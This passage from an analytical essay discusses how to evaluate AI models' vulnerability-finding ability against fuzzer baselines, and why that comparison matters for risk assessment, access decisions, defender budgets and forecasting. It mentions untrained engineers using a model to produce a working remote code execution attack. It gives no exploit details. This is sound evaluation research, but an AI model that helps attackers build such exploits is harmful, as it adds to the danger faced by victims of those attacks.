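The Gondar study is the only one in the table that tested the fuzzer alone, the model alone and the two together on the same bugs, but its agent without a fuzzer had a far smaller budget than the full system.

Matched budgets are the rarest feature, partly for practical reasons. A company that sells model calls knows its own costs, but a fuzzer's cost depends on how many machines happen to be free and how much work a specialist put into the setup. An agent may save that setup work, which can be substantial.

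Researchers could easily close some of the gaps by running a standard fuzzer on each CyberGym task for a day and publishing which ones it solves. The results would separate bugs that a fuzzer finds in a day from those that took it months, though they would not show whether a model can find bugs that fuzzers can't. A model that solves the second kind as easily as the first is probably doing something other than search. A set of bugs that fuzzers missed would be even more useful, and researchers could build one from vulnerabilities that people or agents found in code OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing.

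### When the distinction does not matter

A person assessing a model's risks could object that separating reasoning from search is irrelevant. An attacker can combine the model with fuzzers, debuggers and any other freely available tool, and the harm to victims is the same whichever part found the bug. On this view, the evaluation should test the whole system with the best tools available.

Carlini and colleagues' report supports this view. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and by the next morning they had a working attack. Even if the model had done this entirely by running AFL, the engineers would have gained an ability they lacked. Testing the model without the fuzzer would make it look less dangerous than it is.

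The objection is right about the total danger, but some decisions depend on how much a model adds to it. If a company withholds a model, attackers still have their fuzzers. Withholding it prevents only the attacks that they could not have carried out with older tools, or would not have had the time and skill to attempt. Comparing the model with a baseline of those tools measures that difference. The baseline should include the labour the tools require, because an untrained attacker may be unable to write a harness at all.

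Access decisions also differ by skill. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, including general availability, but blocks other uses that it considers riskier. A fuzzer baseline helps assess the decision to allow bug finding. If fuzzers could find most of the same bugs, allowing the search adds little risk, but if they could not, both defenders and attackers have more to gain from the model.

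Other decisions don't require this comparison. Carlini and colleagues advise software makers to release fixes faster and users to install them sooner, because models can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. That advice holds whatever method the model uses. Similarly, a maintainer who receives a valid report has to fix the bug however it was found, and a company deciding how many people it needs to sort through reports only has to know how many will arrive.

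Defenders need to separate reasoning from search when deciding how to spend money. If an agent mostly repeats what a fuzzer finds, a project with little money should set up a good fuzzer first, since it costs less to run. If the agent finds different bugs, the project needs both. The answer may vary between projects, because a Java program that parses archives and a C program with a good set of harnesses leave very different bugs for an agent to find.

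Forecasting agents' progress also requires separating reasoning from search. If agents worked mainly by searching, Böhme and Falk's exponential law would apply to them, and their results on well-tested software would level off unless budgets grew enormously. Progress through better reasoning need not follow that law, and the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the OSS-Fuzz test came when each model had one run per entry point. But better reasoning would also help a model direct a search. To tell how much of the jump came from reasoning alone and how much from better-directed search, forecasters would need results from runs without a fuzzer, which Anthropic has not published.
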